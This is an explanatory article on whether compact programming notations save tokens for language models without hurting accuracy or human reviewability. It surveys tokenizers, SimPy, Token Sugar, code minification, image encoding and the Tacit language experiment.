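# Token-efficient programming languages for language models: whether models write better code in them, and whether people can check it

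## What is a token-efficient programming language, and why would a model need one?

A token-efficient programming language is one in which programs take few tokens to write. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A token can be a word, part of a word or even part of a single character. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. The language designer José Valim observes in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era* (2026) that models already write most of the code for many software teams.

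Earlier designers had no reason to plan for that. Python's design principles include the maxim "readability counts", and most popular languages follow something like it. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that a computer could interpret code without much of what makes it pleasant to read, such as the spaces around a plus sign or the colon after an `if`. A model still has to produce those characters, which led to the proposal to give models a notation of their own, or at least a terser one.

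### How text becomes tokens

A language model processes text as numbers rather than letters. A separate procedure, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list (the vocabulary) and replaces each piece with a number. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Starting from single characters, a program counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designer wants. The tokenizer then uses the recorded merges to cut up any new text.

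*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through a toy example, the string `aaabdaaabac`. The pair `aa` is the most frequent, so it becomes `Z`, which gives `ZabdZabac`. Next `ab` becomes `Y`, and then `ZY` becomes `X`. The string shrinks from eleven symbols to five, `XdXac`, while the vocabulary gains three entries. Because later merges build on earlier ones, a common word ends up as a single symbol after enough rounds.

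Here is what the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, does to a line of Python, in an example from Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one*. The bars mark the cuts, and a space belongs to the piece that follows it:

`def| add|_|n|umbers|(|a|,| b|):`

That makes ten tokens. The closing bracket and colon share one because programmers so often type them together. The word "numbers" is split in two here, but the same tokenizer keeps it whole when it follows a space, as it does in ordinary prose. Hugging Face then used the same method to build a second tokenizer from a large sample of Python functions. This one kept "numbers" whole and combined each line break and its indentation into one token. It reduced the full three-line function from 36 tokens to 27, a quarter fewer, without any change to Python. So some of the waste that people blame on programming languages comes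 from the tokenizer, which a company can change if it trains its own model but not if it rents one.

### Why fewer characters can mean more tokens

Computers store text as bytes, usually one to four per character. Many tokenizers start with single bytes and merge those that often appear together. English letters take one byte each and are common, so they soon merge into words. For example, "return" with its leading space is a single token in GPT-2. The symbol ⍳ comes from APL, a 1960s language known for one-line programs, and takes three bytes. It is so rare in ordinary text that its bytes may never be merged, which leaves three tokens for one character.

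Martin Alderson's *which programming languages are most token efficient* informally compares solutions to the same small tasks in different languages. APL's solutions averaged 110 tokens, about the same as those in Clojure, a much wordier language. J, a relative of APL that uses only ordinary keyboard characters, averaged 70. Tacit's designer, who devised the language with Anthropic's model Claude, reports on the blog Hauntemplations that candidate syntaxes made of English-like words took fewer tokens than symbolic ones, despite having more characters.

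A token count also applies to only one tokenizer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the same text through two successive versions of Claude. It came to 5,039 tokens in the older version and 7,335 in the newer, 1.46 times as many, at the same price per token. A language designer can tune a notation to a current tokenizer's vocabulary but can't control how later tokenizers will split it.

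### What a token costs

The most obvious reason to use fewer tokens is to save money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest current coding models, lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. A 10,000-token program therefore costs 40 cents to write and 8 cents to read.

Shorter programs also take less time to write, because a model runs its whole network once for each token. Sun and colleagues therefore expect time and energy to fall roughly in proportion to length. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5's speed as 52.8 tokens per second, so those 10,000 tokens take a little over three minutes.

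Models are also limited by their context window, the largest number of tokens they can take into account at once. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a figure of a million for the company's current models, but that space has to hold the instructions, every earlier exchange in the session, the model's own reasoning, and the contents of each file it has opened. According to Anthropic, accuracy and recall also decline as the window fills, so a bigger window doesn't fully solve the problem. Alderson argues for concise languages mostly because of these limits. If code takes up most of the window, terser code should allow a longer working session.

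How much that is worth depends on the session. Each new request normally includes the whole conversation so far, so a file the model read early counts again at every later step. Developers can store the repeated part, and Anthropic then charges $0.20 per million tokens for it, a fortieth of the normal reading price. The stored text still takes up room in the context window.

### The finished program and the work behind it

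The discussion so far concerns the number of tokens in a finished program, or its *surface count*. The *process count* is the number of tokens it takes to get a working program, including the model's reasoning, its failed attempts, error messages and any instructions it needed.

The length of a program can differ greatly from the number of tokens a model uses to produce it, because models now mostly write code as coding agents. An agent writes a file, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, recorded every step that several agents took on 100 programming problems. With Gemma, a small Google model, the median run in Python took 1,820 tokens to reach its first correct solution. The median number of tokens used after that point was 3,628. A shorter notation for the final answer would reduce only a small part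 of the total. Wu and colleagues conclude that the language in which an agent spends most "need not be the one whose programs are longest".

Extra failed attempts can easily cancel out the tokens a shorter notation saves. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent uses 5,000 tokens to arrive at a 600-token program. A notation that cuts the program by a third saves 200 tokens each time the agent writes it out in full. If the unfamiliar notation causes one more failed attempt, that attempt uses at least 400 tokens, plus those for the error message and the reasoning about what went wrong. A notation that left less room for mistakes would save whole attempts, and it might do so without being short.

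Most claims for compact languages count only the tokens in the program itself. GlyphLang's developer, who kept hitting Claude's usage limit in the middle of a project, reports in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News that programs in the new language take about 45% fewer tokens than in Python. The documentation for ilo, another new language, also mentions the tokens used by error feedback and retries, but its headline figure of 10 tokens against Python's 30 counts only one finished function. That comparison is somewhat doubtful, because the Python version uses names like `quantity` where the ilo version uses `q`, and Python would allow the short names too. The documentation also gives the length of the ilo line as 20 characters, when it is 36.

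### Three things that go by the same name

People use "token-efficient language" for three rather different things, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

One kind of token-efficient language is a *re-encoding*, a shorter notation for an existing language that software can convert back without changing what the program does. This relies on the *syntax tree*, which is the structure of a program apart from its layout and punctuation, such as which operation applies to which values and which statements sit inside which loop. `a+b` and `a + b` have the same tree, as do a Python program and its counterpart in SimPy, the compact notation that Sun and colleagues built. *Token Sugar* (2025) takes a related approach, replacing wordy patterns that recur in Python with reversible shorthand, and reports reductions in token count of up to 15.1%. The appeal is that the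 model can write the short form and a converter can expand it, so a reviewer only needs to read normal Python.

A *new language made for models* goes further, since its designer can change what programs can express as well as how they look. Tacit, ilo and GlyphLang are of this kind. No model has been trained on the new language, so somebody has to teach it, usually by putting a description in the prompt, which itself uses tokens. Some languages for models have aims other than brevity. Tov is designed to look like TypeScript because agents already write TypeScript, and Bend is built around machine-checked proofs that a program obeys stated rules.

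The easiest option is to pick *an existing language that happens to be concise*. Alderson compared 19 existing languages, using GPT-4's tokenizer and tasks from Rosetta Code, a site where volunteers solve the same problems in many languages. C needed 2.6 times as many tokens as Clojure. Much of the variation was related to how languages handle types, which specify whether a value is a number, a piece of text or something else. In a *statically typed* language such as C, a compiler checks types before the program runs, and programmers usually have to write many of them out. A *dynamically typed* language such as Python or Clojure checks types while the program runs, so programmers can leave out most of those declarations. Haskell and F# are statically typed, but their compilers work out most types automatically, and both languages came close to the most concise dynamic ones.

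Alderson says the exercise wasn't a scientific study. Dan Luu's *What's the best programming language for coding agents?* objects more sharply that a problem with a 70-token solution is trivial, and that results from trivial programs tend not to carry over to real ones. This is again the gap between the number of tokens in a program and the number a model uses to get it working, and switching to another existing language doesn't close it.

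### From a data format to a crowd of languages

The idea in its present form goes back at least to June 2023, when Matt Rickard asked in *A Token Efficient Language for LLMs* what a notation for models would look like. He wrote one small record (a name, an age, some hobbies, an address) in several data formats. In JSON, a standard format full of brackets and quotation marks, it took 162 tokens with the usual indentation. YAML, which many people find easier to read, took 85. JSON without spaces and line breaks took only 64, though it was just four characters shorter than the YAML, because the tokenizer had merged many of its runs of punctuation. Rickard's own format, "Tok-son", took 61. Academic work followed with SimPy in 2024. In 2025, *The Hidden Cost of Readability* found that layout alone accounts for about 24.5% of the tokens in code, and supplied a tool to strip it out and put it back.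 By 2026 hobbyists could have a model design and build an entire language in a few weeks; Tacit, for example, took 29 days of spare time.

Three tokens is a small saving for a new format, and Rickard ended by wondering whether models would write better JSON than a made-up language. The more general question is whether models write better code in a compact notation, or whether using fewer tokens leads them to make more mistakes.

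The other question is whether people can check code that was never meant for them to read. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, argues that people no longer need to be able to read software as long as someone or something can explain it to them. But if the explanation comes from a model, somebody still has to check that it describes the code accurately.

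## How much shorter can code be made for a model?

The easiest way to get shorter code is to switch to a terser language. C took 2.6 times as many tokens as Clojure in Alderson's comparison, so moving from C to Clojure would remove about 62% of them. But most programmers can't choose a language for its token count, because they have existing code to maintain and colleagues who need to work on it. They can instead shorten the way they write their current language, by removing layout, simplifying the grammar or giving common patterns a shorthand. These methods mostly save less than a quarter of the tokens, and the amount depends heavily on the tokenizer.

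### Switching languages

Rosetta Code, the source of Alderson's programs, has more than a thousand tasks and solutions in nearly a thousand languages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggested a list of 19 popular languages, found the tasks with a solution in every one, and counted the tokens. TypeScript isn't on the list because volunteers had written TypeScript solutions for very few of the tasks. JavaScript used the most tokens of the dynamically typed languages.

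APL and J weren't among the 19 either. Alderson added them later on a smaller set of tasks, so their averages of 110 tokens for APL and 70 for J aren't comparable with the 2.6-fold gap. Clojure, the most concise of the original languages, averaged 109 on the smaller set, so J needed about 36% fewer tokens. APL and J can both express a lot with each symbol, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the tokenizer. With a tokenizer that had its own entries for APL's symbols, the two might need about the same number of tokens.

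It's hard to know how well the 2.6-fold gap carries over to real software. The lines that load the standard library and set up the main function make up much of a ten-line C program, but very little of a ten-thousand-line one. A large C program also has to manage its own memory, which Clojure does automatically, so the gap could shrink or grow. Newer tokenizers could also change it, because they split the same text differently from GPT-4's, which dates from 2023.

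### Taking out the layout

A small loop shows where the tokens in a program go. This one, an example from *Token Sugar*, adds up the numbers from 0 to 7:

```
sum = 0
for num in range(8):
    sum += num
```

GPT-4's tokenizer cuts it into 16 tokens, with ⏎ standing for a line break:

`sum| =| |0|⏎|for| num| in| range|(|8|):⏎|   | sum| +=| num`

*Token Sugar* gives 19 for the same loop, perhaps because its copy had some extra spaces or line breaks.

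Python uses line breaks and indentation to show which statements belong inside the loop, so those have to stay. The four spaces around `=` and `+=` are optional, but removing them saves only one token, leaving 15, because three of the four were already part of a neighbouring token.

Java, C# and C++ mark their structure with brackets and semicolons, so a whole program can be written on one line. A short Java class in *The Hidden Cost of Readability* shrinks from 60 tokens to 47 when written this way. To test whether models can handle such code, the study had ten of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, fill in a missing middle part in 1,317 programming exercises, once with the surrounding code formatted normally and once with the optional formatting removed. An answer counted as correct if the completed program passed its tests.

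These are the results for GPT-4o, along with the savings the same tokenizer gave on a large sample of real source files:

| Language | Saved in real files | Saved in the exercises | Correct with layout | Correct without layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 14.7% | 33.9% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| C++ | 13.2% | 33.7% | 63.7% | 61.8% |
| C# | 13.2% | 26.2% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| Python | 4.0% | 9.4% | 66.4% | 71.5% |

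The study's 24.5% saving is an average across ten models and four languages, measured on the exercises. The saving on real files was about half that or less. A likely reason is that real files contain more comments and longer names, which this method doesn't change.

Accuracy showed no statistically significant drop in any of the 40 combinations of model and language. The largest drop was 4.2 percentage points, for a small Microsoft model working in C++. Accuracy improved significantly in four combinations, including GPT-4o in Python. The study suggests that models may process the logic more easily when there is less surrounding text, but it didn't test that explanation.

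However, the models kept formatting their code normally even when the code around the gap was unformatted. On average, what they wrote was only 2.5% shorter than a fully formatted version would have been. This limits the savings, because the tokens a model writes cost more than the tokens it reads.

Telling a model to leave out layout works for some models and fails badly for others. With a 28-token instruction, GPT-4o wrote 27.2% fewer tokens on average and stayed about as accurate in Java, C++ and C#, but its Python score fell from 71.5% to 59.7%. Given the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 ran words together, writing `staticbool` where C# needs `static bool`, and its C# score fell from 76.4% to 4.4%. Training on examples was safer. After further training on 50 Java samples without layout, Gemini wrote 35.9% fewer tokens and scored 63.7%, against 64.1% for a copy trained on the same samples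 with normal layout.

Individual answers can change even when the average score stays about the same. Li, Deng and Nie (2026), in *TokDrift*, tested nine models built for code and found that even minor formatting changes can substantially alter a model's behavior. The average could still be stable if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Results in *The Hidden Cost of Readability* also hint at this sensitivity to formatting. When the researchers removed only the line breaks from Java code, Gemini scored 62.8%, compared with 67.9% when they removed all the optional layout. They suspect that partly stripped code is rarer in training data than code with no optional layout.

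The study's converter is available as anpl-code's *Deblank*. It now handles eight languages and takes about 76 milliseconds per sample. It restores code to a standard style, such as Python's official guidelines, so a team with its own layout rules would have to run its own formatter afterwards.

### Rewriting the grammar

Removing layout keeps code within the rules of the language, but SimPy, the compact notation for Python from Sun and colleagues, changes Python's grammar, the set of rules for what counts as a valid program. They looked at each keyword, symbol and layout mark in the grammar. They removed those that a parser (a program that works out the structure of code) didn't need, merged pairs that always appeared together, and gave many of the rest a single new token each, 78 in all.

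| In Python | In SimPy |
|---|---|
| `def`, `+=`, `>=` and similar words and symbols | one new token each |
| the line break and indentation that open a block | one new token, START |
| the return to the earlier indentation | one new token, END |
| the colon after an `if`, `for` or `while` line | removed |
| the brackets around a function's parameters | removed |
| `for`, `in` and the colon in a loop | one new token, FOR |
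| `from` and `import` in an import line | one new token |

The new tokens also make some spaces and line breaks unnecessary. `def` was already a single token, but it needs a space to separate it from the next word. A special token can't be mistaken for part of a name, so it doesn't need the space. A line break can also be dropped if the next token could only begin a new line. Sun and colleagues kept `=` and the opening bracket unchanged because common tokenizers often merge them with the text that follows, in which case they take up no token of their own.

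Some changes conflicted with existing Python syntax. For example, a space could separate the items in the list `['1', '2']` as well as the comma does, except that Python already joins two pieces of text with only a space between them. Lists are much more common than joined text, so Sun and colleagues used the space to separate list items and gave joining its own token. Byte-pair encoding follows the same principle of giving the most frequent things the shortest form.

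Following these rules, the loop becomes:

`sum=0 FOR num range(8) START sum ADD num END`

The capitals stand for new tokens, and the spaces next to them are only for legibility. This version has 14 tokens, two fewer than the original. It drops the word `in`, a line break and the separate space before the 0, but adds a token to mark the end of the block.

#### Why the program stays the same

SimPy is only useful as a re-encoding if every program converts back exactly. Sun and colleagues argue that every program does, starting with the smallest parts. Each Python keyword or symbol that they replaced has its own SimPy token, so those parts match one to one. An `if` statement consists of a condition, a block of statements and possibly an alternative. If each of these has the same syntax tree in both notations, the whole statement does too, because both versions join the same parts under the same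 "if" node. The same argument, repeated for every kind of statement, covers any program, however deeply nested.

That argument holds only if each SimPy text can be read in just one way. No general method can decide this for every grammar, so Sun and colleagues checked SimPy's grammar with a standard tool that builds parsers and reports conflicts between rules. It found none. They also converted their collection of Python files to SimPy and back, and got the same text apart from spacing. The reference solutions to a standard set of test problems gave the same results after the round trip.

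People don't have to read SimPy. In what Sun and colleagues call DualCode, one converter turns a person's Python into SimPy before the model reads it, and another turns the model's SimPy into Python before the person sees it. Each conversion takes less than a millisecond for code of up to 500 tokens, and averages at most about 75 milliseconds for files above 5,000 tokens. The converter's main practical weakness is that it needs grammatically correct code, and an assistant that completes code while someone types mostly receives unfinished code. Deblank partly solves this by setting aside the last unfinished block, adding any missing brackets to the rest, and removing those brackets after the conversion.

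#### How much the tokenizer matters

Sun and colleagues converted about 620,000 Python files from GitHub and counted the result with 14 tokenizers. The savings ranged from 8.6% to 34.7%. Five of the tokenizers show the pattern:

| Tokenizer | Tokens in Python | Tokens in SimPy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.33 billion | 0.87 billion | 34.7% |
| CodeLlama | 0.97 billion | 0.84 billion | 13.5% |
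| CodeGen | 0.93 billion | 0.82 billion | 12.6% |
| StarCoder | 0.83 billion | 0.76 billion | 8.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 billion | 0.63 billion | 10.4% |

SimPy saves the most with the least efficient tokenizers. CodeGen's tokenizer is GPT-2's with extra entries for runs of spaces and tabs. Those entries cut the token count of ordinary Python by 30% and left SimPy with far less to remove. GPT-4's tokenizer encodes ordinary Python in 0.71 billion tokens, fewer than StarCoder's uses for SimPy. So the 34.7% saving mostly reflects a problem that tokenizer designers have since fixed in another way. The 10.4% saving is a better guide to what a new grammar could save today, though even that comes from a tokenizer that is several years old.

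#### Whether models can learn it

A model that has never seen SimPy can't be expected to write it, so Sun and colleagues trained three small models. They trained one copy of each on Python only, one on the same files in SimPy only, and one on Python and then SimPy. The table shows the share of problems each copy solved in a single attempt on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, is a rough measure of its size.

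| Model | Python only | SimPy only | Python, then SimPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 4.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 10.0% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| Pythia (1 billion) | 5.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Two of the three models did clearly worse when they learned only SimPy. Sun and colleagues think SimPy may have kept these models from using what they had already learned from ordinary text. That would make sense, since `for` and `in` are English words and a new token means nothing to a model at first. When they learned Python before SimPy, all three did about as well as their Python-only copies. With ten attempts at each problem, the copies trained on both languages did slightly better. CodeGen, for example, solved 15 problems (9.15%) instead of 12 (7.32%).

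I wouldn't read those small gains as evidence that the compact grammar is better for models, because the copies trained on both notations also had more training.

CodeGen's Python-only copy trained for 183,628 steps, and the other copy trained for the same steps plus another 100,288. TinyLlama's score fell from 10.0% to 2.1% when it was trained on only a tenth of the SimPy files after its Python training. These models were weak even in 2024, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly a current model would learn SimPy.

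### Shorthand for whole patterns

A simpler grammar can shorten code only to a limited extent, because most of a program isn't syntax. *Token Sugar* counted the tokens in a large collection of Python files with GPT-4's tokenizer and found that only 25.5% of them were syntax, such as keywords and symbols. No usable grammar could remove all of these, so the saving would be smaller than that. The rest are largely names, values and comments, so a call like `pandas.DataFrame.to_dict()` stays long however simple the grammar is.

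But programmers also write the same combinations over and over. *Token Sugar*, from some of the same researchers as SimPy, gives the most common ones a shorthand. To find them, the researchers took 15,734 Python solutions from LeetCode, a programming puzzle site, and turned each into a syntax tree. They replaced variable names and unusual values with numbered blanks, so that `total += x` and `sum += num` would count as the same pattern. Then they split the trees into subtrees and counted how often each one occurred.

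To qualify, a pattern had to appear in at least five of the solutions, have a shorthand that saved at least one token, and occur in at least 623 of the roughly 620,000 training files, so that a model would see enough examples. This left 799 patterns, each with its own new token.

One of them is a loop that adds items to a list:

`for i in range(n): row.append(x)`

In shorthand, with APPEND for the new token, this becomes:

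`i APPEND n;row;x`

Names that the code creates or changes by assignment go to the left of the new token, and everything else goes to the right in order of first appearance. The new token both identifies the pattern and separates the two groups, so no other separator is needed. A converter looks up the pattern in a table and puts the names back in their places.

The loop that adds up numbers has a shorthand as well:

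`sum;num LOOP 8`

That's 5 tokens, compared with 14 in SimPy and 16 in ordinary Python. The saving is proportionally smaller in longer pieces of code, because much of a program doesn't match any pattern. A six-line program that adds up the digits of a number goes from 40 tokens to 23. The saving is 15.1% across all the LeetCode solutions and 12.9% across HumanEval's reference solutions.

Sometimes two patterns overlap, and the converter can use only one of them. The researchers choose the combination that saves the most in total. They sort the possible shorthands by the line on which each one ends and work through the list with this rule:

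best(*i*) = max( best(*i* − 1), best(*p*(*i*)) + *w*(*i*) )

Here *w*(*i*) is the number of tokens that shorthand *i* saves, and *p*(*i*) is the last earlier shorthand that doesn't overlap with it. The first option skips shorthand *i*, and the second uses it. Suppose one shorthand covers lines 1 and 2 and saves 6 tokens, another covers lines 2 and 3 and saves 9, and a third covers lines 3 and 4 and saves 5. The second shorthand saves the most by itself, but it overlaps with both of the others. Those two save 11 tokens together, so the rule picks them.

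SimPy and Token Sugar can be combined, but their savings partly overlap. On the LeetCode solutions, SimPy alone saved 15.3% of tokens and the combination saved 22.4%. If the two had removed entirely different tokens, the combination would have saved about 30%. Part of the overlap may be avoidable, because the researchers looked for patterns in ordinary Python rather than in code that SimPy had already shortened.

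To test whether models could use the shorthands, the researchers further trained three small models on converted code, with a quarter of the files left in ordinary Python. Qwen-2.5 solved 25.6% of HumanEval problems, compared with 26.2% for a copy given the same training on unconverted code. Llama-3.2 solved 12.2%, compared with 12.8%, and both versions of Pythia solved 6.7%. A difference of 0.6 points is one problem out of 164. The converter could expand every shorthand the models wrote. Their code was 7.7% to 11.2% shorter than its expanded form, less than the 12.9% available, because the models didn't use a shorthand everywhere they could have.

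Without that training, even GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, did far worse with the shorthands. Given the first half of each HumanEval solution and asked to write the rest, it succeeded on 94.5% of them in ordinary Python but only 51.2% when the first half contained shorthands. Adding examples of the shorthands to the prompt raised that only to 54.9%. A newer model might do better, but this is a large loss of accuracy for a saving of about an eighth. For now the method is more useful to companies that train their own models than to their customers.

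### Shorter code in ordinary Python

A model can also write ordinary Python more concisely. In *ShortCoder*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that SimPy is hard for people to read, depends on a converter and would need new rules for every other language. They drew up ten rules for shortening code while keeping it valid Python. For example, `x = x + y` becomes `x += y`, a four-line choice between two values becomes a single line, and a loop that builds a list becomes a one-line expression. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on 828 pairs of longer and shorter programs.

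The trained model averaged 162 tokens per HumanEval problem, down 18.1% from 198. It also solved 61.2% of the problems at the first attempt, up from 47.4%. Brevity probably doesn't explain the improvement. The training examples were correct solutions to short Python problems, much like those in the test, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the longer versions of the same programs.

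These rules also lack SimPy's guarantee, because they change the syntax tree. One of them turns `a = 1` and `b = 1` into `a = b = 1`, which is harmless for numbers. But if both variables start as empty lists, the short form makes them the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to the other. A rewriting tool would have to check for such cases, and a model that has learned to write the short form might miss them.

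Still, much of the available saving may come from good style. A programmer who knows Python's built-in functions would write the example loop as `total = sum(range(8))`. That takes about 7 tokens, nearly as few as the special shorthand, and any model or person who knows Python can read it.

### Removing names and comments

Since most tokens in a program are names, values and comments, the largest savings within one language should come from cutting those. Web developers call this minification and have long used it to make pages load faster. Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, tried it on code that a model reads to fix bugs. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model received up to 100,000 tokens of the project's code and wrote a fix. Source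 code made up more than 90% of all the tokens.

With minified code, GPT-5-mini read 42% fewer tokens per bug attempted, but it fixed 188 bugs (38%) instead of 252 (50%). It still read about 22% fewer tokens per bug fixed. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 64 additional unfixed bugs would do.

Hrubec and Cito also tried the changes one at a time on 100 of the bugs, using GPT-4.1, which fixed 46 of them with the code left as it was:

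| Change | Input tokens saved | Bugs fixed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove built-in documentation (docstrings) | 21.9% | 43 |
| Remove comments | 10.9% | 45 |
| Remove spaces around operators | 8.2% | 41 |
| Use shorter variable names | 2.9% | 38 |
| Use shorter variable names and supply a list of the originals | 2.4% | 43 |
| Reduce indentation | 2.9% | 36 |

Results varied between identical runs, so a difference of three or four bugs means little. But the two kinds of explanatory text together account for about a third of the tokens, and removing either one made little difference to the number of bugs fixed. Shortening variable names doesn't seem worthwhile. It saved very few tokens, because a common word is often a single token already, and it removed the clues that the original names gave the model.

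The drop for indentation came from invalid Python. Hrubec and Cito told the model to write its corrections with the normal four spaces per level, but it sometimes failed to. They expect that restoring the indentation automatically would fix much of this. SimPy and Deblank already use a converter to do so.

### Sending code as a picture

Many models accept images, and companies bill for an image by converting its size into a number of tokens. A page of code can cost much less as an image than as text. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026) compared the two in 675 pairs of requests and found that images reduced billed input tokens by 86.5% for Anthropic's models, 80.6% for OpenAI's and 75.8% for Google's Gemini. For small pieces of code on Gemini, however, the image cost more than the text.

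That study didn't test whether the models could still read the code accurately, which matters because one wrong character can break a program. A smaller picture uses fewer tokens, but its letters are also smaller. *CodeShrink* (2026) therefore chooses a resolution for each piece of code, and reports almost no loss of accuracy on tasks such as code completion. Pictures only save tokens when the model reads code, because it still has to write its own code as text.

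## What has come of languages designed for, or by, language models?

SimPy and Token Sugar are built on Python, but the designer of a new language has to write a compiler and then teach the language to models that weren't trained on it.

PulseAugur's *New catalog details 21 AI agent programming languages in 3 camps* reports the launch of a community catalogue of languages for AI agents, all from late 2025 or after. Some designers try to make the syntax easier for a model, some build in rules that a machine can check, as Bend does with proofs, and others concentrate on how several agents work together. Tacit is an especially useful case because its author measured how well models learned it and reported that the language had missed its main goal.

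### What Claude proposed for Tacit

In April 2026 a programmer who had long wanted to create a language asked Claude what its ideal one would look like. On the blog Hauntemplations, the author boils the answer down to four ideas:

- There should be one standard way to do anything, with no coding styles and no *syntactic sugar*, which is optional shorthand for common operations.
- The same program should have several notations, for writing, debugging, compiling and storing it, all with the same syntax tree.
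- The language should track *effects*, meaning whatever a function does besides returning a result, such as reading a file or setting aside memory. If one function reads a file, every function that calls it gets the same label, so a model can look up what the code does without working it out.
- Programs should take few tokens.

The first and last ideas conflict. Much of Python's brevity comes from syntactic sugar. For example, `text[2:5]` picks out three characters from a piece of text, and a language without that shorthand needs more code to do the same. This conflict affected Tacit's evaluation, which first compared Tacit with Python. Tacit's author later decided that was unfair because Python has so much shorthand, and switched to Rust, a wordier language with similar memory guarantees. But for anyone who just wants to use fewer tokens, Python is still the right comparison.

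### Why words took fewer tokens than symbols

To choose a notation, the author had Claude generate two syntax trees, one small and one large, and compared them in five candidate notations. The author counted the tokens with OpenAI's open-source tokenizer and also used the counts that Anthropic's service returns. The examples below show the end of the small tree in three of the notations. This part returns the second number in a pair if the first isn't zero. The token counts are approximate and are for GPT-4's tokenizer.

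| Candidate | Code | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-expressions | `(4 (8 0 @fst) (8 0 @snd) #0)` | 28 | about 21 |
| Symbols | `? / 0 @fst / 0 @snd #0` | 22 | about 14 |
| Words, compact | `if pair.fst then pair.snd else 0` | 32 | about 11 |

S-expressions, the bracketed notation of Lisp, need a pair of brackets for every operation. The symbolic version is the shortest in characters, but `?` and `if` each take one token, so replacing one with the other saves nothing. It also refers to variables by number, and GPT-4's tokenizer usually makes the space before a digit a separate token. The other two candidates were variations on the wordy version. All three wordy versions took significantly fewer tokens than the S-expressions and the symbolic version, and the author picked the compact one of the three.

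### Three views of one program

The compact notation became Tacit's *authoring view*, the only one that a model normally reads or writes. Here is a small calculation in that style:

`let width = 5 in let height = 7 in @mul width height`

Tacit stores programs in a second form, the *canonical view*, which has no names:

`(let (int 5) (let (int 7) (app (app (sym mul) (var 1)) (var 0))))`

Each variable is now a number that counts back through the definitions. `height` is the nearest, so it becomes 0, and `width` becomes 1. Renaming `width` doesn't change the stored text. The stored file therefore changes only when the program's structure does, and two functions that differ only in their names have identical text. The software can find such duplicates by comparing a short fingerprint of each function.

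A third file, the *metadata view*, stores the names, comments and effects. Software recreates the authoring view from the other two files whenever a model needs it.

This idea long predates Tacit. yoric (2026) gives the example of TeXmacs, a document editor that stores a file in its own format and can display it in any of three syntaxes. Software could similarly generate a view designed to help human reviewers. Tacit's author planned an inspection view for difficult debugging but hadn't built it at the time of the write-up.

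Effect tracking has a large practical drawback. Tacit can't call libraries written in other languages, because it can't determine what their functions do. A separate program in C or Rust has to load those libraries and pass data between them and the Tacit program.

### What happened when models tried to write it

Claude suggested teaching the language with a *primer*, a text in the prompt that contains explanations, correct examples, mistakes to avoid and details of compiler errors. To set up a test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote solutions to 47 simple tasks in Tacit, Rust and Python, with access to the whole project. Four mid-tier models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini) then attempted the tasks in Tacit with only the primer.

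With the first primer, which was about 10,000 tokens long, 6% of the programs gave the right output. The success rate reached 61% at about 13,000 tokens, then fell to 51% by about 16,000. That drop is about five of the 47 tasks, so some of it may be chance, but longer explanations had stopped helping.

The author then added a standard library, a set of ready-made functions for common jobs like handling lists and text. A later version of the test also showed each model its compiler errors and allowed up to two more turns to fix them. In that version, Sonnet succeeded on 98% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 on 92%, Haiku on 47% and GPT-5.4-mini on 45%. The author doesn't give first-try rates with the library in place, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra turns. The two smaller models, which somebody trying to save money would most like to use, still failed more than half the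 tasks.

Tacit programs still took two to three times as many tokens as the equivalent Rust, not counting the primer, and about twice as many after more work on the library. The primer had grown to over 26,000 tokens. The author suggests spreading the primer's tokens over a long session, but this only works if each program saves tokens. Tacit uses more tokens than Rust on every program, so a longer session widens the gap unless models need fewer attempts in Tacit. The author thinks they might, but didn't measure how many attempts the same models needed in Rust.

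There are other reasons to treat the numbers as rough. Opus wrote the Rust programs and weaker models wrote the Tacit ones, so part of the difference in length may come from the models. The author also revised the primer using the same 47 tasks that measured its success. Models wrote the entire compiler, and the author had never programmed in Rust, so a compiler bug could have made a correct program fail.

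One example on the blog, a program that checks whether a number is prime, shows where some of the tokens go. It has 19 lines, four of which only read the number. The loop has to track both the number and the divisor it's currently trying, but its function takes only one argument, so the program multiplies the number by 50,000 and adds the divisor, then separates them again on the next round.

That workaround contains a bug. After trying 49,999 as a divisor, the program moves on to 50,001, which is too big for the space set aside for it. The overflow adds 1 to the number being tested and leaves a divisor of 1. Since 1 divides everything, the program answers "no", so it would reject the prime number 4,294,967,291. Neither effect tracking nor a test that uses only small numbers can catch this sort of mistake.

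### Is training the real barrier?

Tacit's author concludes that nobody can make a new language more token-efficient than existing ones, because models haven't trained on it. The author thinks real savings would require a company to develop the language, the tokenizer and the model together, and expects this to happen eventually.

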